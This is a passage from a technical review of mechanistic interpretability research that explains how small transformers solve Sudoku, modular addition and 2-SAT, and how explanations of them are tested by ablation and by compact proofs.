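In each case, illegal moves became more plausible in the head's region and slightly less plausible elsewhere. This is good evidence that these heads enforce the rules locally, because general damage to the network would have affected moves inside and outside the region similarly.

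The effect is modest, though. A rise of 0.94 to 1.69 logits multiplies the odds of an illegal move by 2.6 to 5.4, so a move with a probability of one in a million would still be very unlikely. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report that the network ever chose an illegal move. For comparison, their edit along a presence direction after layer 4 lowered the logit of the move the network would otherwise have made by about 25.

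Some of that gap probably comes from the size of the edit, and some from redundancy. If this head were the only source of information about columns 4 to 6, the network should treat many forbidden digits there as ordinary candidates without it. A rise of 1.4 logits suggests that other components carry the same information. Using an average also removes only the part of the head's output that varies with the clues and keeps the part that is the same on every board.

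### Why the heads attend where they do

Kniazev and Fijalkow analyse the heads' OV circuits but do not fully explain the QK circuits. Their maps show that a head attends to columns 4 to 6, but not what in its queries and keys causes this.

At the end-of-clues token, the head might find its region using only the embeddings of the placement tokens. Every placement token names its cell, so its embedding could give it a key that matches the head's query whenever the cell lies in columns 4 to 6. The head would then need no other information about the board. One test is to take the dot product of the query at the end-of-clues token with the key of each of the 729 placements and check whether the scores depend on the cell's column. However, by layer 4, three layers have already added information at each clue's position, and the keys may depend on that information.

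It is also unclear how the heads relate to the presence facts. Kniazev and Fijalkow describe the heads as working on the representation of these facts. But the probes read the stream at the end-of-clues token, while an OV circuit reads it at the positions the head attends to, which here are the clues. Information stored at the end-of-clues token can therefore influence a head there only through the head's query.

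The heads in layers 5 and 6 may therefore be fetching the clues again, even though the presence facts are already available where the result is needed. Or they may be reading partial summaries at the clue positions, since each clue can attend to the ones before it. Probing those positions would help to distinguish these explanations, as would editing the presence directions and recording what each head writes. The findings about the representation and the heads are each well supported, but the connection between them hasn't been tested.

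### The digit is settled before the last MLP

The attention heads lower the scores of digits that a cell can't take. After layer 8's attention, when only the last MLP remains, these reductions and everything else in the residual stream have produced a clear ranking of the digits in most cells that are naked singles.

Kniazev and Fijalkow applied the logit lens at this point to 487,725 board states containing a total of 1,073,757 naked singles. In 98.77 per cent of cases, the correct digit had the highest logit of the nine digits in the cell. On the 80,919 boards with exactly one naked single, the correct digit's logit usually exceeded the runner-up's by a wide margin.

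A simple sum would be enough to get this ranking right. In R2C6, the naked single from the example grid, 8 is the only digit that appears in none of the cell's row, column or box. If each appearance of a digit there lowers its logit, only the 8's logit is not lowered, so 8 ranks first regardless of how many times the other digits appear.

The remaining 1.23 per cent amounts to about 13,200 placements. If such cases were spread evenly and each led to a wrong move, a grid that needed 50 naked singles would be solved only about 54 per cent of the time, but the network solves 97.5 per cent of grids. Most of these cases must therefore have little effect on the share of grids solved. They may cluster on a few difficult boards, the network may fill other cells first, or the last MLP may correct the ranking. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't say which of these explanations is correct.

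### Ninety-one neurons that pick the cell

Ranking the digits within a cell doesn't determine which cell the network fills. Kniazev and Fijalkow tracked the logits through the layers and saw the last MLP raise those of all nine digits in a naked-single cell at once. They then searched that MLP for the neurons responsible.

The 3,456 neurons and the board's 81 cells make 279,936 pairs. For each pair, the activation gap is the neuron's average activation when the cell has one candidate minus its highest average for any other number of candidates. Nearly all the gaps were close to zero, but a small group were much larger. A cutoff of 3.0 selected 91 neurons, which cover the whole board, with one neuron for each of 71 cells and two for each of the other ten.

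Kniazev and Fijalkow then projected the neurons' output vectors onto the unembedding to see which logits they raise. On average, a neuron raises the logits for the nine digits of its own cell by 3.00, with a standard deviation of only 0.10 across the digits, and lowers the logits for other cells by about 0.03. The increase ranges from 0.87 for the weakest neuron to 4.48 for the strongest, but even the weakest raises all nine logits for its cell almost equally.

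The geometry of the unembedding lets a neuron boost all nine digits in a cell by writing along a single direction, the sum of their unembedding vectors. The vectors of two different digits in the same cell have an average cosine of about 0.22. If the nine vectors have equal lengths, each has a cosine of √((1 + 8 × 0.22)/9) ≈ 0.55 with their sum, compared with 0.33 if they were orthogonal.

The same vector has almost no effect on neighbouring cells. For example, the vector for a placement elsewhere in the row, outside the box, has a cosine of about 0.20 with the vector for the same digit in the neuron's cell and about −0.018 with the vector for each of the other eight digits. These nine cosines nearly cancel, summing to 0.20 − 8 × 0.018 ≈ 0.06. For a digit in the neuron's own cell, the sum is 1 + 8 × 0.22 = 2.76, nearly 50 times as large.

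### Why an equal boost commits the network

It may seem odd that a neuron would raise eight wrong digits along with the right one. Softmax explains why this does no harm. Let z_d be the logit of digit d in a cell, and let b be the boost that all nine digits in that cell receive. Then:

P(d in this cell) = e^b e^(z_d) / (e^b × C + R)

Here C is the sum of e^z over the nine digits in the cell, and R is the same sum over all other tokens. As b grows, nearly all the probability goes to the cell's digits. Within the cell, digit d's share is e^(z_d)/C, which doesn't depend on b.

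This example uses only two of the board's empty cells. The first, R2C6, is a naked single. Before the last MLP, its 8 has a logit of 6 and its other eight digits have logits of 0. The second cell has two candidates with logits of 6 and seven other digits with logits of 0. We then add 11.4, the size of the effect in the ablation below, to all nine of R2C6's logits.

| | Before the boost | After the boost |
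|---|---|---|
| 8 in R2C6 | 32.9% | 98.1% |
| The eight wrong digits in R2C6, together | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| All digits in the second cell | 66.4% | 0.002% |

Before the boost, the second cell had two-thirds of the probability because it had two plausible digits, but afterwards it has almost none. The 8 holds 98.1 per cent of R2C6's own probability both before and after, so the boost determines which cell the network fills without affecting its choice of digit for that cell. If the wrong digit had been ahead, the boost would have committed the network to it just as firmly.

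This division of labour fits the earlier finding that an edit along the direction for row 2 and digit 8 changed the digit in R2C6 but not the choice of cell.

### Removing the neurons

To test causality, Kniazev and Fijalkow collected 1,000 held-out boards with two naked singles each. On each board, they took the cell the network was about to fill and replaced the activation of its neuron, or of both neurons if it had two, with the average. They used the second naked single as a control.

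The logit of the intended move fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the other naked single rose by 0.66. The effect is large and specific to one cell. It is the strongest causal result in the account because the control differs only in which neuron the experimenters changed.

The boost of 3.00 is most likely per unit of activation. Kniazev and Fijalkow describe it as what a neuron adds whenever it fires, but they calculated it from the output weights alone. If so, an activation about 3.8 above average would explain the larger drop of 11.4, and such an activation is plausible for neurons selected for a gap of at least 3.0.

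Other explanations are unlikely. Only the final layer normalisation and the unembedding come after the last MLP, so no later component could amplify a boost of 3 into one of 11. The ten cells with two neurons raise the average, but not nearly enough.

Layer normalisation may also explain the small rise in the control's logit. Removing a large vector shortens the stream, and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains. If the logit was about 17, scaling it up by 4 per cent would add nearly 0.7. The neuron's slightly negative effect on other cells could contribute about 0.1.

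The change in probability is also consistent with this. The intended move's logit falls by 11.4 and its rival's rises by 0.66, which cuts the odds of the intended move against its rival by a factor of about 170,000. The intended move's probability falls to almost zero, so the drop of 0.59 must be roughly its original probability. We would expect a value a little over half when two moves are about equally good and the experimenters always target the one to which the network assigns the higher probability.

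The ablation results don't show whether the boost is equal for all nine digits in a cell. Kniazev and Fijalkow report the ablation's effect on the correct digit but not on the eight wrong ones, which should also fall by about 11.4 if the boost is equal. The evidence for an equal boost therefore comes from the weights.

### How does a neuron know that one candidate is left?

The output side of these neurons is clear, but their input side, where the representation would have to connect to the decision, is not. Kniazev and Fijalkow call the decision circuit "fully interpretable", but they analyse the neurons' output weights and not their input weights, so they don't show what the neurons read. The following argument relies only on the definitions of candidates and neurons, with no new experiment.

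A neuron activates when a weighted sum of the stream's contents is high enough. Suppose the stream contained only the presence facts, and the neuron for a cell added up how often the cell's row, column and box contain each digit. If eight digits appear once each, the total is 8 and the cell has one candidate. If four digits appear three times each, the total is 12 and the cell has five candidates. A neuron that activates at 8 will also activate at 12, when it shouldn't. Reversing the sign of the weights doesn't help, because a neuron that activates at 8 would then also activate at 0, when no digit has appeared and the cell has nine candidates.

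Different weights for different facts don't solve the problem either. Consider four boards on which the cell is empty and its box contains no other digits:

| Board | Digits in the row | Digits in the column | Candidates for the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9 |
| B | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 9 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| D | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 |

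Boards A and B together contain the same presence facts as C and D together. The neuron's sums for A and B therefore add up to the same total as its sums for C and D, whatever the weights. If A and B are both above the neuron's threshold, at least one of C and D is too. So a neuron whose only inputs are presence facts cannot reliably detect naked singles.

The near-perfect candidate probes don't solve this, because they don't show that a neuron can read the candidates and count them. A probe can succeed when the stream holds only a graded total of absences, from 0 to 3, for each digit, because the probe applies its own threshold. A neuron that adds these totals for all nine digits gets 27 minus the number of presences, so the same problem remains.

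Some earlier nonlinear step has to turn the graded totals into something closer to yes or no. Two steps would be enough. Let a_row, a_col and a_box be 1 if digit d is absent from the row, column and box, and 0 otherwise:

- one unit per cell and digit: k_d = max(0, a_row + a_col + a_box − 2)
- one unit per cell: n = max(0, 2 − the sum of k_d over the nine digits)

The first unit gives 1 for a candidate and 0 for any other digit. The second gives 1 when one candidate is left and 0 when there are two or more. It would need another input to make it give 0 once the cell is filled. The scheme takes 729 units of the first kind, far fewer than the 24,192 neurons in the seven earlier MLPs. The network may do it differently, for example by spreading the computation over many neurons or using attention, which is also nonlinear. Kniazev and Fijalkow don't locate this step.

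The two-step scheme may also explain why, in the editing experiment, most of the probability stayed in R2C6 after the edit marked the 8 as used up in row 2. The edit should have left R2C6 with no candidates, so a neuron that detects exactly one candidate should have stopped activating, and the probability should have moved to other cells. A unit like n would activate even more strongly, because it outputs 2 when there are no candidates. Possibly, though, the network had counted the candidates before the edit, so the change never reached the neuron.

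Recording the neuron's activation during the edit would distinguish these possibilities and provide the first direct test of the connection between the presence directions and the decision. Another easy check would be to project the neuron's input weights onto the candidate directions. If the neuron counts candidates, it should have about the same negative weight on all nine.

### Moves and layers without an explanation

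The 91 neurons are about 0.3 per cent of the network's MLP neurons, and they handle only the most common type of move. The network also makes moves for which Kniazev and Fijalkow identify no mechanism.

Boosting all nine digits equally is not enough to solve a hidden single. In R3C7, the hidden single from the example grid, it would not favor any of the cell's four candidates over the others. To pick out the 1, the network has to compare cells along the row.

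On a board with no naked singles, the network's leading predictions included several hidden singles. The 4s at R5C9 and R1C1 were each forced by their row, column and box, while the 2 at R7C3 was forced only by its column. But the network left out some other hidden singles and gave weight to a 4 at R9C7, which was correct although no simple rule justified it. This is only one board, but the predictions don't look like the output of a clean rule. They might come from a graded score that adds up how few places a digit has left. The heads' tendency to raise a digit in neighbouring columns would contribute to such a score.

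The mechanism for guesses may be closer to the one for naked singles. If a cell has two candidates, boosting both equally would give each about half the probability, which is the best possible prediction because the solver tries them in random order. So there could be neurons that detect two candidates, but the published search looked only for neurons that respond to only one candidate. The network must also recognise when a guess has failed and when to begin one, which depends on there being no single anywhere on the board.

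Backtracking is harder still because of the causal mask. Earlier positions can't attend to later ones, so the keys and values of placements made under an abandoned guess stay the same after the guess fails. Any correction has to happen at later positions. Queries there might avoid the abandoned placements, or the pop token might gather information from them and write something that cancels their effect.

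The only evidence so far is a preliminary observation in a forum post about the network, in which the probe for column 7 briefly marked a failed 5 as unavailable. This suggests that the network keeps some record of the failure. The observation doesn't show which heads write the record, how the network removes the other abandoned placements, or what happens when one guess is nested inside another.

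The first three layers are also largely unexplained. By layer 4, the network has combined separate clues into facts about rows, columns and boxes, but Kniazev and Fijalkow identify no head or neuron in the earlier layers that does this. The specialised heads they ablate are all in layers 4 to 6. They studied one trained network, and they leave open whether networks of other sizes, or networks trained on traces without backtracking, develop the same representation and neurons.

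## Modular addition: an account that reaches the weights

Nobody has shown why the Sudoku network's heads attend where they do or what its naked-single neurons read. Researchers have got much further on both questions with a smaller transformer that does modular addition. The task is to find the remainder when the sum of two whole numbers from 0 to P − 1 is divided by P, the modulus. Hours on a clock add this way with P = 12, so ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock.

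The standard explanation comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They set P to the prime 113 and gave a one-layer transformer three tokens: the numbers a and b and an equals sign. The transformer had to produce the answer at the equals sign. It has a residual stream of 128 dimensions, four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and no layer normalisation. Only 113 × 113 = 12,769 questions are possible, so an experimenter can check any claim about the network on all of them.

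Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the questions. It soon got all of these right but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions climbed to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed jump, called grokking, is strong evidence that the final network does more than look up memorised answers.

### Adding numbers by adding angles

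The network places each number n on a circle at the angle wn, where w = 2πk/P. The frequency k is the whole number of times the numbers from 0 to P − 1 wind round the circle. The embedding holds the point's coordinates, cos(wn) and sin(wn), for a handful of frequencies.

To add a and b, the network has to add their angles. A full turn changes nothing on a circle, so the remainder takes care of itself. But the network has coordinates to work with and no angles, so it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

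- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third identity turns the result into a score for each possible answer c:

- cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For any given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store, so the last step is linear. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b modulo P.

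Take P = 7 and the sum 5 + 4, which leaves a remainder of 2. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4 degrees apart. The 5 has coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and the 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). The first two identities give a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and a sine of 0.88 + 0.10 = 0.97 (after rounding), which are the coordinates of the 2. The third identity then gives these scores, shown with the scores for frequency 2:

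| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

At either frequency alone, the right answer, 2, scores only 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers. Those wrong answers differ between frequencies, so adding the scores widens the gap to 1.60. With 113 possible answers, the gap at a single frequency is much smaller. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five frequencies, and all five waves peak together only at the right answer.

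### Where the products come from

The identities require multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b, but most operations in a transformer only add. Attention is an exception because a head multiplies an attention weight by a value, and both can depend on the inputs.

The query comes from the equals sign, which is the same in every question, so a head's scores form a fixed table with one entry per number. In each of the four heads, a single wave accounts for between 92 and 99 per cent of the table's variance. The equals sign gives itself almost no attention, so softmax divides nearly all the weight between a and b, according to the difference between their entries. Softmax is curved, but a straight line fits it well here, and substituting that line slightly lowered the network's loss.

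Leaving out a similar term in sines, the weight on a is then A = 0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)), where α is a constant, and the weight on b is 1 − A. Suppose that the head copies sin(wn) from each number n. Its output is:

A sin(wa) + (1 − A) sin(wb) = ½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

Multiplying out the last term gives −α sin(w(a + b)), which the algorithm needs, plus terms that depend only on a or only on b.

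Two of the heads form products like this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two share frequency 42, with opposite attention patterns and nearly identical values. Their products cancel, and together they write a stronger copy of both inputs at all five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suspect the heads amplify the inputs because weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, keeps the embeddings small.

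This explains routing because it traces each head's attention back through the QK circuit to the embedding. As with the "+" model, having only one layer makes the tracing much easier.

The analysis of the heads also implies that the remaining three frequencies, 14, 41 and 42, reach the neurons only as separate sines and cosines of a and of b, so the neurons must form the products of these terms themselves. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' activations contain these products, but didn't explain how a neuron that only adds its inputs and cuts off negative values could produce them.

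### Keeping and removing frequencies

With P = 113, there are 56 distinct frequencies. The embedding has sizeable components at six of them, and the later parts of the network use five. If the network uses this algorithm, the combined matrix from neurons to logits should contain only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. These ten directions reproduce the matrix with an error below 0.55 per cent of its size. Along each direction, a single wave in a + b explains 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activity.

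The individual neurons are a little messier. For 433 of the 512, a formula made of sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance. There are about 1.4 million logits, one for each combination of a, b and c, and a formula with five fitted coefficients explains 95 per cent of their variance.

A good fit can still miss what matters to the network, so Nanda and colleagues also replaced or removed parts and measured the loss, which is lower for better predictions:

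| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the neurons' terms in a + b at the key frequencies | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random, with equal probability on all 113 answers, would give a loss of about 4.73. Removing the ten directions makes the network's loss higher than that. Keeping only what the explanation describes makes the network slightly better than the original, so the parts left out seem to interfere mildly. The size of the improvement deserves little weight, though, because the losses before and after it are so small that a 70 per cent reduction changes the average probability of the right answer in the seventh decimal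 place.

Replacing neurons with formulas comes close to the demanding test of building parts by hand and putting them into the network, but the replacement was partial because Nanda and colleagues left the 79 neurons without a good formula unchanged. Four more networks with different random seeds each used three or four frequencies, mostly different ones. Removing those frequencies, or keeping only them, gave the same results as in the first network.

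The explanation also made training easier to understand. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss of partly trained versions of the network, keeping only the five frequencies in their logits. This loss began to fall after about 1,400 passes, thousands of passes before accuracy on unseen questions jumped. The network had gradually developed the general solution while memorised answers still interfered with its output on those questions.

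### Different arithmetic on the same circles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and found that a very similar network can work differently. They trained two one-layer transformers with P = 59. One had ordinary attention and learned the clock. The other had attention fixed to give a and b equal weight, which rules out multiplying through the attention weights. That network also learned circles, but used the points inside them.

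With equal weights, attention can only average the two points. The average is the midpoint between them, and its position follows a simple rule. For P = 7 and frequency 1, these are the midpoints of all the pairs that add up to 2:

| Pair | Angle of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 51.4° | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 51.4° | 0.62 |
| 4 and 5 | 231.4° | 0.90 |
| 3 and 6 | 231.4° | 0.22 |

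All four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Doubling either angle gives 102.9 degrees (after subtracting a full turn from the larger result), the position of 2 on the circle. The MLP therefore has to double the midpoint's angle. The points nearest to each line form two opposite slices, hence the name pizza.

The distance from the centre carries over to the logits. For each frequency they are:

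- clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor weakens the pizza algorithm when a and b are almost opposite each other, like 3 and 6 above, because the midpoint is then near the centre and all the logits are small. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint, the centre.

Zhong and colleagues used this weakness as a test. They reduced the second network's embedding to one circle at a time and compared its logits with both formulas. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula about 75. With its main circle alone, the network got 32.8 per cent of sums right and failed at particular values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent, because pairs that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. The clock network reached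 100 per cent with three circles.

When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, they found sharp switches between the two algorithms. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used no circles at all. The two algorithms are a serious warning for end-to-end accounts because both of the original networks embed numbers on circles, so someone who had studied only their representations would have explained them the same way.

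### One algorithm or several

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two are versions of a single procedure. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder leaves a set of possible numbers, and only 10 is in both sets.

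A prime modulus has no smaller factors to divide by, but the frequencies can serve a similar purpose. In the example with P = 7, the answers that score well are 1, 2 and 3 at frequency 1, and 2, 5 and 6 at frequency 2. Only 2 is in both sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets. The members of an exact coset all have the same remainder and a neuron responds to them identically, but in an approximate coset the scores fall gradually with distance round the circle.

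On this view, a network needs enough frequencies to rule out every wrong answer, and the number should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues prove a version of this for idealised neurons with randomly chosen frequencies. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that with seven frequencies there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer's logit exceeds every other logit by a quarter of its own value. Trained networks followed the logarithmic pattern over a wide range of moduli. In networks of one to four layers, McCracken and colleagues could also replace the neurons with fitted waves, generally without losing accuracy, although the later layers of transformers needed products as well as plain waves.

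This is good evidence for a common plan, but the plan is less detailed than the algorithms it covers. It doesn't predict that, when both networks are cut down to one circle, one will fail on opposite pairs and the other won't. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) hypothesizes that both networks approximate the same map, from a pair of angles to their sum, through different intermediate steps. An end-to-end account has to include those steps, so it must treat the clock and the pizza as two explanations.

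Researchers can also miss the circles if they look for the wrong ones. An earlier study of modular multiplication found components at all frequencies and no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) relabels each number by its discrete logarithm, the exponent that turns a fixed base into that number, and extends the clock account to a transformer trained on multiplication. With modulus 7 and base 3, for instance, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, so multiplying them means adding the exponents 5 and 4.

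Why training produces these waves is a separate question. McCracken and colleagues report that one-layer networks without a learned embedding use every available frequency, and that adding an embedding or another layer reduces this to a few. They don't know why. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a neuron-by-neuron derivation for two-layer networks, in which the random starting weights determine each neuron's final frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) says the question is still not fully answered, and objects that one earlier theory assumes the waves from the start.

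### Scoring an explanation by what it can prove

Ablation is a weak guide to how much of the computation an explanation covers. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter measure. They turn the explanation into a program that computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights, and they prove that the bound holds.

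The explanation is scored on how close the guarantee comes to the true accuracy and on how few arithmetic operations the program needs. Without an explanation, someone can run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous number of operations, or can guarantee an accuracy of at least 0 per cent with no computation. A good explanation should make a strong guarantee possible with few operations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the scores as measures of accuracy and simplicity, and notes that improving one tends to worsen the other.

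The main difference from ablation is that a proof has to assume that the parts the explanation leaves out take the values most harmful to the network, rather than their average values. Otherwise, the guarantee might fail on some input.

Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one head and no MLP. Their explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, regardless of the last number in the sequence. When 60 appears with three 59s, it gets a little over half of the attention, so even a correct network can be right by only a small margin.

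Of the 102 proof strategies they compared, these four show the pattern:

| Proof strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Treat the QK and OV circuits separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Also use the finding about larger numbers | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Simplify the QK circuit further | 31.6% | 2²¹ |

Separating the circuits means the proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Using the rest of the explanation reduces the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points, because every simplification leaves out a small effect and the proof must assume the worst case for each one.

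The guarantee weakened most when errors accumulated. The QK circuit is a product of four matrices, and nearly all of it is explained by a single pattern, in which attention rises with the size of the number. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four matrices separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why such errors don't accumulate.

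So a poor score may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it is right but surrounded by harmless noise that can't be shown to be harmless without a lot of computation. There is still some evidence that the score tracks the explanation's quality. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantees were tighter for networks whose QK circuit was closer to the simplified pattern. The method also exposed a gap in the explanation that the head copies the number. Gross and colleagues found no way to check the copying without multiplying out the whole OV matrix, partly because they didn't understand how a 32-dimensional stream copies 64 different numbers.

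### How the neurons double an angle

The explanation of modular addition had a similar gap in the MLP. Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP on every input and confirmed that it doubles angles, the equivalent of the brute-force proof. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to explain how the MLP doubles them. They trained 151 pizza networks with P = 59 and 512 neurons each, and studied one closely.

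Each neuron in that network works mainly at one frequency and has a phase φ, an angle that determines which midpoints activate it. Ignoring the distance from the centre, its activation is cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ) when that is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron adds a multiple of cos(wc + 2φ) to the logit of each answer c. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase.

A neuron is most active when the midpoint lies in its preferred direction, and it most strongly supports the answer at twice that angle. Midpoints on opposite sides of the centre activate different neurons, but these neurons support the same answer because their preferred directions differ by half a turn, which becomes a full turn when doubled.

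One neuron gives only a crude vote. The phases are spread fairly evenly round the circle, however, so adding up all the neurons at one frequency is like estimating the area under a curve with many thin rectangles. The exact area is:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Here φ runs over a full turn, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is the wave that peaks at the correct answer.

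This description let Yip and colleagues prove a bound on the error for all inputs at once, in time proportional to the number of weights. The curve can't be too steep, so the widths of the rectangles limit how far the estimate can be from the true area, whatever a, b and c are. At the four frequencies of the network they studied, the bound was between 48 and 70 per cent of the average size of the exact value. Any bound below 100 per cent means that the explanation contributed information to the proof. The actual errors were only 3 to 5 per cent, so the proof doesn't capture most of what makes the estimate good. Yip and colleagues attribute this to errors that partly cancel between neighbouring rectangles, an effect they couldn't calculate efficiently. The bound also covers only the MLP, so it doesn't guarantee that the whole network answers correctly.

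In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. Phase doubling held closely at all the main frequencies in 78 of those 100, and the phases were roughly evenly spread in 54. So the explanation describes a common solution that some networks only approximate.

The pizza formula leaves out a weaker second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the neuron's main frequency. Because of this wave, the clock formula fitted the final logits better than the pizza formula in the network Yip and colleagues studied, explaining 98 per cent of the variance against 86. For each frequency, the wave contributes a term proportional to −cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)). When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, cos(w(a − b)) is close to −1, so the term supports the right answer where the pizza formula fails.

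Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles at double the frequency in their embeddings and concluded that these contributed little to the predictions. Both findings can be true, since the extra wave may reshape the logits substantially without changing many answers. But a network that does pizza arithmetic and produces nearly clock-shaped logits is hard to classify from its output alone.

Yip and colleagues kept attention fixed, so their result doesn't automatically apply to the network of Nanda and colleagues, where the heads form some of the products. But it shows that ordinary neurons can turn plain sines and cosines into waves in a + b, as the neurons in that network must do for frequencies without a multiplying head.

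*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) extends compact proofs beyond modular addition to networks that learn other group operations, such as combining two reorderings of a list. These networks had rival explanations too, and *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) had found that most of the evidence for one fit the other equally well. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that more detailed explanations gave better guarantees in these studies. It applies the same perspective to crosscoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that learn one dictionary for several layers, and identifies the need to write each proof by hand as the main obstacle to applying compact proofs to larger models.

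*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) avoids the handwork by proving a much weaker guarantee than one that covers all inputs. Its general-purpose method certifies that an attention mechanism found on one input persists when that input changes slightly. The method has run on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but its guarantee loosens as the network gets wider.

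## A logic solver judged against stated axioms

Nanda and colleagues tested their account of modular addition by replacing neurons with formulas, while Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced heads and neurons with their averages. Because each team chose its own tests, it is hard to say which account is more complete. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* that the notion of a mechanistic interpretation is often ad hoc. They propose axioms that any such interpretation should satisfy and apply them to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true.

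On their account, the first layer groups the formula's symbols into clauses, and neurons in the second layer test the clauses against possible answers.

### Two formulas

A 2-SAT formula contains variables that can be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, and a clause joins two literals with "or", so it is true if at least one of them is true. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true.

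Take three clauses:

- x1 or x2
- not x1 or x3
- not x2 or not x3

If x1 is true, the second clause requires x3 to be true, and the third then requires x2 to be false. That assignment (TFT for short) satisfies all three clauses, as does FTF, so the formula is satisfiable.

Now add two more clauses:

- x1 or not x2
- not x1 or not x3

If x1 is true, x3 has to be both true and false. If x1 is false, x2 has to be both true and false. The longer formula is therefore unsatisfiable.

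This reasoning follows the consequences of one choice, and a standard algorithm for 2-SAT does the same for every literal. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when it contains a variable that must be false if it is true and true if it is false. The algorithm's running time grows linearly with the length of the formula.

A cruder method is to try every assignment. Three variables have eight possible assignments, and the five variables in Palumbo and colleagues' task have 32, few enough for a small network to have a neuron for each assignment. But each extra variable doubles the number, and 50 variables have about 10^15, so a network that relies on this method can solve only problems of the size it was trained on.

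### From symbols to clauses to assignments

The transformer can't skip the grouping step, because the same literals can make a satisfiable or an unsatisfiable formula depending on how they are paired. The ten literals in the five clauses above can be rearranged like this:

- x1 or x2
- x1 or x3
- not x1 or not x2
- not x1 or not x3
- not x2 or not x3

TFF satisfies all five. A network that recorded only which literals occur, and how often, would have to give both formulas the same answer.

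The two literals of a clause are at different positions, so an attention head has to bring them together before an MLP can respond to the pair. With five variables, only 40 clauses can join two different variables, so a list of those present would fit easily into a residual stream of modest width.

Testing an assignment is then simple enough for one neuron. An assignment fails as soon as it makes both literals of some clause false. If v is the number of clauses that it violates, a neuron with the output max(0, 1 − v) is active only when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. Eight such neurons would handle the two formulas from the beginning:

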